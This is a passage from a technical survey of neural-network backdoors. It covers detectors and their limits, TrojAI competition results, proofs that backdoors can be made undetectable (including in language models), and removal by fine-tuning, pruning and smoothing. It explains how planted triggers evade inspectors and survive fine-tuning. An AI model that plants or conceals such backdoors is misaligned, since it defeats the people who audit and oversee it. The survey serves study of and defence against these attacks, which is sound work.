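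The search also covers only the kind of change it was designed to find. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran Neural Cleanse on a large collection of models. It detected all 20 MNIST models with BadNets patches and flagged none of 22 clean ones. On CIFAR-10, where the attacks included subtle changes to the whole image, it detected only 53% of the backdoored models and flagged 18% of the clean ones.

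A semantic backdoor has no added pattern to find, because its trigger is a natural kind of image that doesn't belong to the network's task. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) made such backdoors by training CIFAR-10 classifiers on an extra group of images, such as a category outside the classifier's task, all labelled as one of the ten classes. They did the same with Imagenette, a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs. K-Arm was no better than guessing at detecting the backdoors in five of their six sets of models.

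Berta and colleagues' own method compares the suspect network with a clean reference. They imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service, supplies the data and knows the training recipe. The authority trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models, whose backdoors need not match the provider's. It then runs all the models on the same images and checks whether the suspect's scores are about as close to the clean models' scores as those are to one another. With ordinary test images, this classified all 28 models correctly in three of the six sets and made two mistakes in each of the others. These results slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Berta and colleagues chose their measure of distance after trying many on some of the same models. More importantly, the method needs the training data and recipe, which someone who downloads a model rarely has.

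### Looking for marks in the weights

Weight analysis avoids the search. The last layer of a classifier usually computes the score for label i as wᵢ · f + bᵢ, where f is the list of features that the earlier layers extract from the image. If those layers end with a ReLU, no feature is negative, so raising a label's weights cannot lower its score. A backdoor's target label must score highest on triggered images of every class, and therefore across a much wider range of features than the other labels. Training often achieves this by raising the target label's weights. A TrojAI team at the University of California, San Diego, therefore adds up each label's weights and tests whether any total is an outlier.

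Other methods compute many statistics from the weights of every layer and train a second classifier to separate clean networks from trojaned ones. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not what the network computes, so two clean networks trained from different random starting points can have weights that look very different. Sorting each layer's weights before comparing them removes the differences in order but also discards information about position. Reese and colleagues report that sorting helped a lot on some digit and traffic-sign models trained from scratch, but made results worse on a set of TrojAI traffic-sign models, where the unsorted weights had already worked almost perfectly.

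DFBScanner (Yu et al., 2026) detects backdoors by computing up to 62 statistics of a model's last layer and comparing them with those of clean models. It needs no images and takes about a millisecond per model. In a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, it caught 97.2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged two clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.95%. On a second collection of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the detection rate was again 97.2%, but the false-positive rate rose to 4.2%.

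If backdoors are rare, a false-positive rate of 4.2% makes most alarms false. Suppose a model-sharing site hosts 10,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors. DFBScanner would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 415 clean models, so four out of five alarms would be false. The scanner also has to be calibrated on clean and backdoored models with similar architectures and training data. Calibrating it on only half of the attack types lowered the detection rate by at most about two percentage points, so the calibration models don't need to cover every attack.

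DFBScanner depends on the attacker not having planned for it. Yu and colleagues tested it against an attacker who first trains a clean network, then freezes the last layer and trains the backdoor into the earlier layers. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of these backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, where it also flagged about 6% of clean ones, and caught 2.5% on traffic signs. The attack lowered the network's accuracy by two to three percentage points and the trigger's success rate by eight or nine, losses that many attackers would accept.

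*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, introduces HTell. HTell feeds random numbers into the last layers, in place of the features that an image would produce, and checks whether the network predicts one label suspiciously often. Random testing is more likely to work here than on whole images, because random images almost never contain the trigger, whereas random features often land in the enlarged region that belongs to the target label. In tests on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, HTell caught 99.0% of the backdoors with a false-positive rate of 2.1%. If the attacker has copied the last layers from a clean network, however, those layers contain no enlarged region to detect.

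### What the TrojAI competitions found

TrojAI tested detectors more strictly than most papers do, because the competing teams never saw the models used for scoring. In each round, the organisers published part of a new collection of models for the teams to learn from and kept the rest on a server at NIST. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which the server ran on the hidden models without internet access, so the team could not inspect a suspicious model by hand. The server then posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams could submit a new version about twice a day and could have used the scores to tune a detector to the hidden models by trial and error, so the organisers held back another set of models to check for this.

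The training sets became smaller over the years. In some later rounds, teams received only one clean and one trojaned model to calibrate their detectors, which is closer to a real user's position.

The main metric eventually became the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The table shows the best AUC that the teams' chapters report for each family of methods, excluding large language models.

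| Models and date | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, four rounds, 2020–21 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Small text models, five rounds, 2021–22 | 0.77 (one round) | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
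| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Game-playing agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models, August 2023 | 0.97 | – |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These are good results, but an AUC of 0.93 still means that the detector ranks 7% of such pairs the wrong way round. The AUC also does not show where to set the alarm threshold, so two detectors with the same AUC can have quite different false-positive rates at the setting a user needs. The label "trigger inversion" is also loose in places. The detector for game-playing agents measures how strongly the agent's decisions depend on each part of what it observes, and does not reconstruct a trigger. Trojaned agents showed, for example, no aversion to walking into lava.

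The two rounds with object detectors, networks that locate and label several things in one picture, suggest when weight analysis works. The 2022 round used two architectures and a single dataset, so the models were alike apart from their trojans, and simple statistics were enough to find them. The 2023 round mixed datasets and architectures. The best weight analysis there scored 0.75, and a simpler version that had scored 0.96 the year before scored close to chance. Many of the later models started from the same published network, which makes weight analysis easier because a trojan detector can subtract the original weights and examine what changed. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, detection was less accurate on larger networks, although Reese and colleagues warn that other differences between the networks may have contributed.

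Trigger inversion remained more effective on the mixed object detectors, but it took a lot of computing time. Existing scanners needed an average of about 50 hours for one object detector from the 2022 round, and the competition allowed ten minutes. The best-performing team in 2023 had to limit its search to likely pairs of classes and to patches with a simple polygonal outline.

#### Detectors that know their own round

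A detector can do well on hidden models and still generalise poorly to other backdoored models, because the hidden models are produced in the same way as the published ones. The organisers tested this by running the detectors from three successive image-classification rounds on the models from all three. Several detectors that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. One team's third-round detectors worked well on that round's models but badly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's detectors became more general as the programme went on, and by the fourth round they also worked well on second-round models and fairly well on third-round models.

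Many detectors also did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, so they had partly memorised their training examples. The organisers saw no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set, since scores on the extra held-back models were about the same. The scores are therefore fair estimates of how well a detector works on more models from the same source. But a user who downloads a network from a stranger needs to know how well a detector works on models from a different source, and the cross-round tests suggest that detectors often do worse on those.

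#### Triggers that work only some of the time

TrojAI's image triggers worked almost every time, which made trigger inversion easier. Neural Cleanse's formula adds a penalty for every image that a candidate patch fails to move to the target label. If a planted patch works on only half of the images, the search may well return a larger patch that works on all of them, in which case the planted one will not stand out.

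A similar problem arose with object detectors, even when the triggers were reliable. Some of these backdoors responded only to a very exact pattern, and the search recovered just an approximation, which often worked on only 50% to 70% of images. Optimised patches can also succeed more than half the time on clean object detectors, so the team couldn't identify the backdoored ones by success rate alone and had to use the network's confidence in each detected object as well. A trigger designed to work only half the time would presumably be even harder to detect, and an attacker might lose little by using one, since many attacks need to succeed only once.

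#### Removing a trojan after finding one

TrojAI also ran rounds in which the teams tried to disable a trojan without damaging the model. The score, called fidelity, is the fraction of the attack success rate that the treatment removes multiplied by the fraction of the accuracy that it preserves. A treatment that halves the success rate without reducing accuracy scores 0.5.

On traffic-sign classifiers, simple pruning (deleting some of the weights) left the trigger working on 24% of images and reduced accuracy on clean models to 51%. The best method Reese and colleagues describe for this round uses 300 reference images to correct the network's internal signals while it runs. It kept accuracy at 96% or more, but the trigger still worked on 7% of images. Measuring that rate requires knowing the trigger, which the organisers had planted but a user may not know. Reese and colleagues conclude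 that complete removal remains unsolved.

### Why every detector has to assume something

All of these detectors rely on some assumption about the attacker, for example that the trigger is small or that the backdoor leaves a detectable trace in the last layer. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work without such an assumption, except when the data are extremely simple.

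Backdoor detection can be described as a game that starts with a fair coin flip. On heads, a standard training procedure receives N samples from a clean distribution P₀. On tails, an attacker first replaces each sample, with probability γ, with one from a backdoor distribution P_b, which may change both the image and its label. The detector must then determine whether the coin landed heads or tails. Random guessing is wrong half the time, and the aim is a single detector whose error rate is at most α for every allowed pair of P₀ and P_b.

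Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs of distributions with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β, since there would be nothing to detect if the two distributions were the same. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When β is small, anyone who knows both distributions can almost always easily tell a single clean sample from a single backdoored one, so the condition favours the detector.

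The paper considers four types of detector, each with at least as much useful information as the one before:

- Type 0 has the trained network and some extra clean samples, like a user who has downloaded a model.
- Type 1 has the training data itself and the extra clean samples.
- Type 2 has the training data and knows P₀ exactly.
- Type 3 has the training data and knows both P₀ and P_b exactly.

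Type 3 is a classical problem in statistics, and the detector can succeed. If every sample has been replaced (γ = 1) and β is 0.001, one sample is enough to bring the error rate down to 0.05%. Without knowledge of P_b, the situation changes completely. Let |X| be the number of different samples that could possibly occur, which the paper calls the size of the alphabet. A Type 2 detector can reach an error rate of α only if

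N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) ln(1/(2α)) ).

For large alphabets, the right-hand side is roughly √(β|X| ln(1/(2α))), so the training data required grows with the square root of the alphabet's size. If the alphabet is infinite, then for any detector, however much data it has, there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing. Types 0 and 1 have less information, so the same limit applies to them, however many clean samples they have.

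A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean samples are drawn uniformly from the |X| possible records, while the attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of the records and draws only from those. Someone who knows which records the attacker picked can tell the two datasets apart after a sample or two. To anyone else, both look like lists of unrelated records until a record repeats. By the birthday paradox, repeats in the attacker's data become likely only after about √(|X|/1000) samples.

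With β = 0.001 and an allowed error rate of 10%, the bound is more than 10⁹⁴² training images for MNIST and more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10. Even Adult Census, which has about 32,000 records, would need over a billion. Of the eight datasets that Pichler and colleagues consider, only small tables have bounds close to a feasible number. Conversely, they prove that detection is always possible if the alphabet is small enough for the amount of data.

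These enormous numbers apply to a detector that must cope with every possible clean distribution and every possible attack. A defender who knows that the data are handwritten digits already knows far more than the theorem assumes. The detector in the game also has to decide whether somebody altered the training data, not whether the network has a working trigger, and in the example with the secret list there need not be one. However, the limit is statistical, not computational, so extra computing power doesn't help the detector.

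Pichler and colleagues recommend that researchers testing detectors report false positives, since most published evaluations cover only backdoored models. They also recommend letting the attacker adapt to the detector, but not the reverse. By that standard, the relevant detection rates for DFBScanner are 11.7% and 2.5% rather than 97%.

The theorem doesn't rule out detection in specific scenarios, and some published methods work in them. A defender who has good reason to expect a small fixed patch can search for one, and in the MNIST test Neural Cleanse found all 20.

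## Can a backdoor be hidden from every efficient check?

The detectors in Pichler and colleagues' theorem fail because they lack information about the clean data or the attack. Cryptography can hide a backdoor even from an inspector who knows the attack algorithm, the training data and every weight in the network, because finding the backdoor would take too much computation.

### What "undetectable" means

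Early definitions of a backdoor were informal and, as *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) points out, guaranteed nothing about detection. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues defined backdoors formally in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on its own records, but the company may have kept a secret way to get any application approved by adjusting the last few digits of the requested amount.

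The definition involves three algorithms:

- Train is the honest training procedure. It draws examples from a distribution D and returns a classifier H, which labels each input 1 or −1.
- Backdoor also draws examples from D, but returns a backdoored classifier B and a secret key.
- Activate takes the key and an input x, and returns an input x′ within a small distance γ of x such that B(x′) = −B(x).

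A test T receives one of the two classifiers and outputs 1 to raise an alarm. Its advantage is

|Pr[T(B) = 1] − Pr[T(H) = 1]|,

the gap between its true positive rate and its false positive rate. A perfect test has an advantage of 1 and a useless one has an advantage of 0. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, for instance through the length of the key. Negligible means that the advantage eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c.

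A black-box tester can only query the classifier, while a white-box tester can also inspect the architecture, weights and training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because anyone who has the weights can also run queries.

Under this definition, B must be as accurate as H on D, because otherwise measuring accuracy would tell them apart. The definition also depends on Train, so a backdoor that is undetectable among models from one training procedure may be obvious among models from another. The honest models used for comparison largely determine how worrying each result below is.

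### A check that only the attacker can pass

An attacker could store a password in the network and make the network change its answer whenever the input contains that password. But anyone who examined the weights could then find the password and use it.

Digital signatures avoid this problem. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Someone with only the public key can check a signature but can't produce one for a new message. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoored network treats one part of each input as a message and another, less noticeable part as its signature. The network contains only the public key, which it uses to check the signature. If the signature is valid, the network outputs the label the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original network.

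"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The backdoor changes the network's output only when the input contains a valid digital signature, so a tester who found an input on which the backdoored and original networks disagree would have forged a signature, which is computationally infeasible. Having the weights doesn't make forgery feasible, but it may let the tester notice that the network contains a signature check, so the theorem doesn't give white-box undetectability.

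The backdoor is also non-replicable: seeing many triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one, since each signature is valid for only one message. The trigger is therefore different for every input. Pham and Sun's method could correctly return SAFE for a network with this backdoor, because no fixed patch activates it. Trigger inversion fails because the signature check rejects practically every input that the search tries, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow.

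### Hiding the trigger in random weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to random Fourier features, an older method that trains only the last layer of a two-layer network. The classifier computes

score(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

and outputs the sign of the score. Honest training draws each vector gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and each bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1, then keeps them fixed while it fits the weights wᵢ.

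The attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution tied to a secret vector k, so that every gᵢ · k is very close to a half-integer such as 3.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by a whole number of cycles plus a half, which reverses its sign. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, and cos(2π × 3.6) is about −0.81. The score also reverses sign because all its terms do, whatever the trained weights are.

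The vectors gᵢ fall into thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction k and look like ordinary Gaussian vectors in every perpendicular direction. An inspector would have to find this one direction in a high-dimensional space, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, the grids formed by all whole-number combinations of a set of vectors. The theorem assumes that at least one of two standard lattice problems has no efficient quantum algorithm: estimating the length of the shortest vector, or finding a full set of short vectors. Under that assumption, the backdoor is white-box undetectable. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumed hardness of sparse principal component analysis (Sparse PCA).

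The trigger here is the same for every input, so anyone who has one triggered input and its original can subtract them to get the key. The trigger is a universal perturbation, but it swaps the two labels instead of sending every input to one target label.

Although the backdoor is undetectable, its key may give the attacker nothing that others can't get by searching. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their trigger changes an input far less than ordinary adversarial examples do. But *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples for this network than the key provides. A rough calculation makes this plausible. The secret vector has a length of at least 2. In an honest model, adding a random vector of that length typically shifts each cosine by a cycle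 or more, so the new label has little to do with the old one.

### From random features to trained networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is very hard to understand. A company might do this for legitimate reasons, such as protecting its trade secrets or training data.

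The theorem uses a strong form of obfuscation called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee isn't enough by itself, because a backdoored network and its original don't compute quite the same function. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore also assume that one-way functions exist, and prove that every such pipeline has a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

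The result is theoretical for now, because known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are far too slow for real networks. It also depends on the honest supplier obfuscating the model. A buyer who refuses obfuscated networks avoids this attack, though the supplier then has to reveal the weights in readable form.

The same paper extends the idea to language models. Text has no low-order digits to hide a signal in, so the construction uses steganography, which hides a message in the choice of words. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another language-model backdoor, which no efficient adversary can trigger without the key, even with access to the weights. That backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector might still discover it.

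#### Pre-trained image classifiers

In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues published a method for backdooring ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. It alters the fully connected layers at the end and leaves the feature-extracting layers unchanged. The method adds random noise to some groups of weights, plus a component along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. The trigger is a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24/255 and moves the image's features in the secret direction.

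The proof compares this network with the clean reference described earlier, a copy that received the noise but not the secret component. Telling the two apart is an instance of Sparse PCA, in which an observer must decide whether a set of random vectors varies equally in all directions or slightly more along one hidden direction with few non-zero coordinates. An observer with enough time can solve this by trying every small set of coordinates, but no fast method is known when the extra variation is weak enough, as it is in this attack.

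The team tested three architectures on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs, running each combination ten times. The average attack success rate ranged from 60.8% for a ResNet-18 on traffic signs to 99.6% for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The same triggers sent an average of at most 29% of images to the target label on the untouched networks. Three detectors that search for triggers, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of only 0.12 in distinguishing the backdoored networks from the noisy copies.

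However, the backdoors also lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points. On house numbers, the noisy ResNet-18 copies averaged 94.3% accuracy and varied very little between runs, while the backdoored versions averaged 85.2%. A defender who has test images, as Choudhary and colleagues assume, could usually tell the two apart just by measuring accuracy. Some of the networks in the experiment were therefore detectable, although this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about what happens as the layers become ever wider. The vision transformers are better evidence for the attack, since their accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%.

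The guarantee is also weaker than the usual cryptographic one. The advantage must approach zero as the layer's width d grows, but it need not become negligible, so an advantage that shrinks as slowly as 1/log d would be enough. Choudhary and colleagues explain that known algorithms for Sparse PCA, which are slow but faster than brute force, rule out a negligible bound.

The theorem compares the backdoored network with a noisy copy of the original, so it doesn't prevent an inspector from distinguishing the backdoored network from the original without noise. A model-sharing site could try to reject every model whose last layers contain this kind of added noise. Choudhary and colleagues would call that detector unsound because it also rejects harmless models. The site might accept those rejections, since few honest suppliers have a reason to add such noise.

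### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot reveal

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a construction that hides a backdoor even from tests with unlimited running time. Its backdoor produces collisions instead of flipped labels. A collision is a pair of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output.

Collisions arise when a network's first layer compresses its input. Suppose the layer multiplies an input of n whole numbers by a random Gaussian matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. There are 2ⁿ vectors z whose entries are all 1 or −1, so some will make all m entries of Az very small by chance. With n = 20 and m = 2, for example, there are about a million such vectors, and the best of them should make both entries of Az roughly a thousandth of their usual size. Adding that z to any input x barely changes the layer's output, since A(x + z) =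 Ax + Az.

Every honestly generated matrix of this kind therefore has collisions, but nobody knows how to find good ones efficiently in large matrices. An attacker can choose z first and then draw a random matrix that nearly cancels it. The result looks almost exactly like an honestly generated matrix, but the attacker knows a collision for every input.

The main result, Theorem 7, applies to networks that meet three constraints:

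- The first layer is a compressing Gaussian matrix that training doesn't change.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither shrink nor stretch the distance between two points too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The bi-Lipschitz constraint ensures that any collision comes from the first layer. It excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows a "leaky" version that multiplies negative numbers by a small constant. It also excludes later layers with fewer outputs than inputs, such as the last layer of most classifiers. The construction therefore suits networks that produce embeddings, lists of numbers that other programs use to compare images or documents.

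For any efficient training procedure that meets the constraints, Theorem 7 gives a backdoored version with two properties. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. No test can have a larger advantage than this distance, however long it runs. The strength of the backdoor is at least about

2ⁿᐟᵐ / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. Strength compares the output distance in the best collision that an efficient adversary can find with the distance in the attacker's own collisions. A strength above 1 means that the key gives the attacker a real advantage, which the random-features backdoor failed to do.

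With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1, and the formula for strength gives about 10²⁷/β. The guarantee is much less useful for small networks. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a demonstration network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with n = 784 and m = 256. For those values the formula gives about 0.02 even if β is 1, so the theorem guarantees no advantage.

Detection is also easier in small networks. Because each row of the backdoored matrix is almost perpendicular to z, the squares of its entries add up to slightly less than expected. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that checking this sum is an efficient test with an advantage of about √(m/n). At the size of the Fashion-MNIST network, the test would identify the backdoored matrix about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The advantage shrinks as n/m grows, but it isn't negligible in the cryptographic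 sense.

In another experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted much stronger collisions in matrices with 100 columns and compared them with the best that three search algorithms could find. The planted collisions had outputs smaller than those the algorithms found by a factor of hundreds of millions. However, collisions this strong are outside the range in which honest and backdoored matrices stay statistically close. The researchers think detecting them may still be computationally infeasible, but they leave this open.

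Hiding the backdoor requires no cryptographic assumption. The construction needs one only to show that other people can't find equally good collisions, and the assumption is again that lattice problems are hard. The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 doesn't affect the lattice assumptions in either construction, because it attacks lattices with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices.

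| Construction | Honest models for comparison | What the inspector may use | Assumption | What the key provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Any | Queries | One-way functions | Any label for any input |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Random Fourier feature models | Weights and training data | Hard lattice problems | The opposite label, which others can also obtain |
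| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Any network, obfuscated after training | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Any label for any input |
| Pre-trained classifiers (Choudhary and colleagues) | A trained network with added noise | Weights and test data | Hardness of Sparse PCA | The target label for most images |
| Collisions (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Networks with a fixed, compressing random first layer | Weights and unlimited time | None for hiding, hard lattice problems for the key's advantage | A different input with nearly the same output |

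### A robustness certifier is also a backdoor detector

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying robustness. They argue that if no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a robust one, no efficient method can certify the robust one. The argument is correct, but it also implies that if an efficient method can certify a robust network, that method can distinguish it from a backdoored one.

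A robustness certifier tries to prove local robustness at a distance ε. Suppose the certifier is sound and efficient, and that in a backdoored network every input has a neighbour within ε that gets a different label. The certifier can never succeed on that network, because the network isn't robust at any input. Suppose also that it succeeds on a fraction p of inputs to honestly trained networks. An inspector can then run it on one random input and flag the network if it fails. This test distinguishes backdoored from honestly trained networks with advantage p. If p is 40%, trying ten random inputs gives at least one certificate for an honestly trained network 99.4% of the time and never gives one for a backdoored network.

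A given training procedure therefore can't have both a white-box undetectable backdoor that works on every input within distance ε and an efficient certifier that succeeds on a substantial share of inputs at that distance. If the backdoor exists, the honest models can't be efficiently certified. For random-feature models, this seems to be because the honest models aren't robust at that distance. If people without the key can find adversarial examples in the backdoored models, the same search must work about equally well on honest ones, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor.

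Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their random-features attack still works if the last layer is trained with a method that makes linear classifiers certifiably robust. But that method certifies the layer only against small changes to the features, and the trigger, though a small change to the input, reverses the sign of every feature.

The signature-based backdoor exists for every training procedure, so no certifier that only queries the network can prove any network robust at a distance large enough to insert a signature. A certifier that reads the weights doesn't have this limitation. Smoothing avoids it by certifying a different classifier, which averages the network's answers over noisy copies of the input.

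Certified training can defend against undetectable backdoors as well as ordinary adversarial examples. A buyer can refuse any network if too few inputs can be certified. This works even if the supplier is dishonest, because a certificate rules out every trigger within its radius. If 40% of inputs are certified, a trigger within that radius can change the labels of at most 60%.

The certified radius is a severe restriction in practice. Choudhary and colleagues' trigger changes pixels by up to 24/255, three times the largest change in the certified-training results for CIFAR-10 discussed earlier. Even at 8/255, certified training reduced accuracy a lot. An attacker who knows the radius can also design a trigger that exceeds it.

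### Why robustness certificates don't exclude collisions

Robustness requires that similar inputs get the same label. A collision violates the opposite requirement, that sufficiently different inputs get different outputs:

for all allowed x and x′ with x ≠ x′, ‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ > δ.

Robustness and collision resistance are unrelated properties. A network that gives every input the same output is perfectly robust, so a certifier would approve it at any radius, but every pair of inputs collides.

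Adding z to an image changes every pixel by one brightness step. The Euclidean distance between the two images is √n steps, or 28 for a Fashion-MNIST picture, but the largest change to any pixel is only 1/255 of the brightness range. A robustness certificate at that radius would guarantee that the two images get the same label, which is consistent with the collision. To make the change more visible, Bogdanov and colleagues added a scaled-up z to a picture of a boot. The network's output for the altered picture was still much closer to its output for the original than its output for another picture of a boot was.

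Collisions are harmless by themselves in a ten-label classifier, since many different images are supposed to share a label. They matter when a system uses the outputs to decide whether two inputs are the same. If a service compares embeddings to find copies of a banned image, an attacker with the key could make an innocent image match the banned one and get it removed.

A verifier could be given the collision property directly, since it is a statement about pairs of runs, like global robustness, but the result would be of little use. Honest compressing matrices also have collisions, so in a small enough network an exact verifier would find one whether or not anyone had planted it. In large networks, finding a collision as good as the attacker's is infeasible under the lattice assumption.

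### Hard to find does not mean impossible to prove

Most of these theorems limit what efficient algorithms can do, but don't show that no proof exists. If a ReLU network is robust around a given input, a proof exists, because branch and bound would find one given enough time. That proof may be too long to find or write down in practice. An exact verifier with enough time would also find the trigger in a network with a hidden signature check, but it would have to forge a signature to do so.

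The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, on average over the attacker's random choices, so they don't rule out verifying a particular small network. A digit classifier with three layers of 10 neurons is almost certainly too small to contain a secure signature check, so the theorems don't undermine Pham and Sun's proofs about such networks.

Proving that a backdoor exists can be easy for someone who has the key. They could publish an ordinary input and a triggered one, and anyone could run the network on both. Proving that there is no backdoor might also be easier for the supplier than for the buyer, because undetectability is defined for an inspector who has only the model. An honest supplier might be able to build a proof of robustness during training and deliver it with the weights, even if nobody could efficiently reconstruct it from the weights alone. Checking the proof could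 be quick, and a sound checker would never accept such a proof for a network whose trigger lies within the stated radius. None of these papers shows that large networks have proofs short enough for this.

Unlimited computing time would help an inspector detect a backdoor in a random-features model, but not a collision backdoor. In a random-features model, the inspector could search for a vector that reverses every cosine, and finding one would be strong evidence of tampering because honest models almost never have one. Searching a compressing matrix for collisions would find them in honest and backdoored networks alike. A network has a collision backdoor when somebody already knows one of these collisions, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

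## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

A user who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. The goal is to get correct outputs whether or not anyone has tampered with the network. The cryptographer Or Zamir compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes removing a backdoor without detecting it as the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative examples of triggered inputs. Someone who has downloaded a model usually can't obtain them.

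### Fine-tuning and pruning

People usually try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning, which continues training on a small clean dataset, or by pruning, which deletes neurons or weights. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the rest. The hope is that the backdoor relies on parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't need.

Choudhary and colleagues hid backdoors in the last layers of image classifiers, then tried to neutralise them by fine-tuning. They retrained those layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean images, about 1% as many as in the original training set. The table shows the average attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

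| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5% → over 99% | 75.5% → 71.1% | 75.0% → 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% → 40.3% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 60.8% → 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6% → over 99% | 95.5% → 63.6% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

In two of the nine cases, the trigger's success rate fell to 4.9% and 3.1%, about the same as on an untouched network. In several others it hardly fell. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't tell these cases apart. Accuracy on clean images is also misleading. On CIFAR-10, a single pass of fine-tuning raised the backdoored convolutional network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original network's 80.2%, but the trigger still worked almost every time. Fine-tuning had repaired most of the accuracy loss that might have revealed the backdoor.

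Pruning fails when the backdoor doesn't sit in a few idle neurons. *RAMP* (2026), which presents an attack on malware detectors, reports that fine-pruning gave only limited protection, apparently for this reason. Pruning also can't remove a backdoor that an attacker has built into the network's architecture instead of its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) explains that the defender has to find the malicious connections before cutting them out.

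An attacker can even make a network immune to fine-tuning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in their 2022 paper that anyone can convert a network into one that computes the same function but that gradient descent can't change, whatever the training data. The converted network has one extra layer and protects its weights with a kind of error correction, so altering any single weight doesn't change the output. Every entry of the gradient is therefore zero. A user would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, but the theorem shows that fine-tuning can't be guaranteed to work on every network.

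### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing changes how people use a network without modifying it. To classify an image x, the user makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If a trigger changes the image much less than the noise does, the noisy copies of the clean and triggered images have similar distributions, so the network must assign each label in similar proportions.

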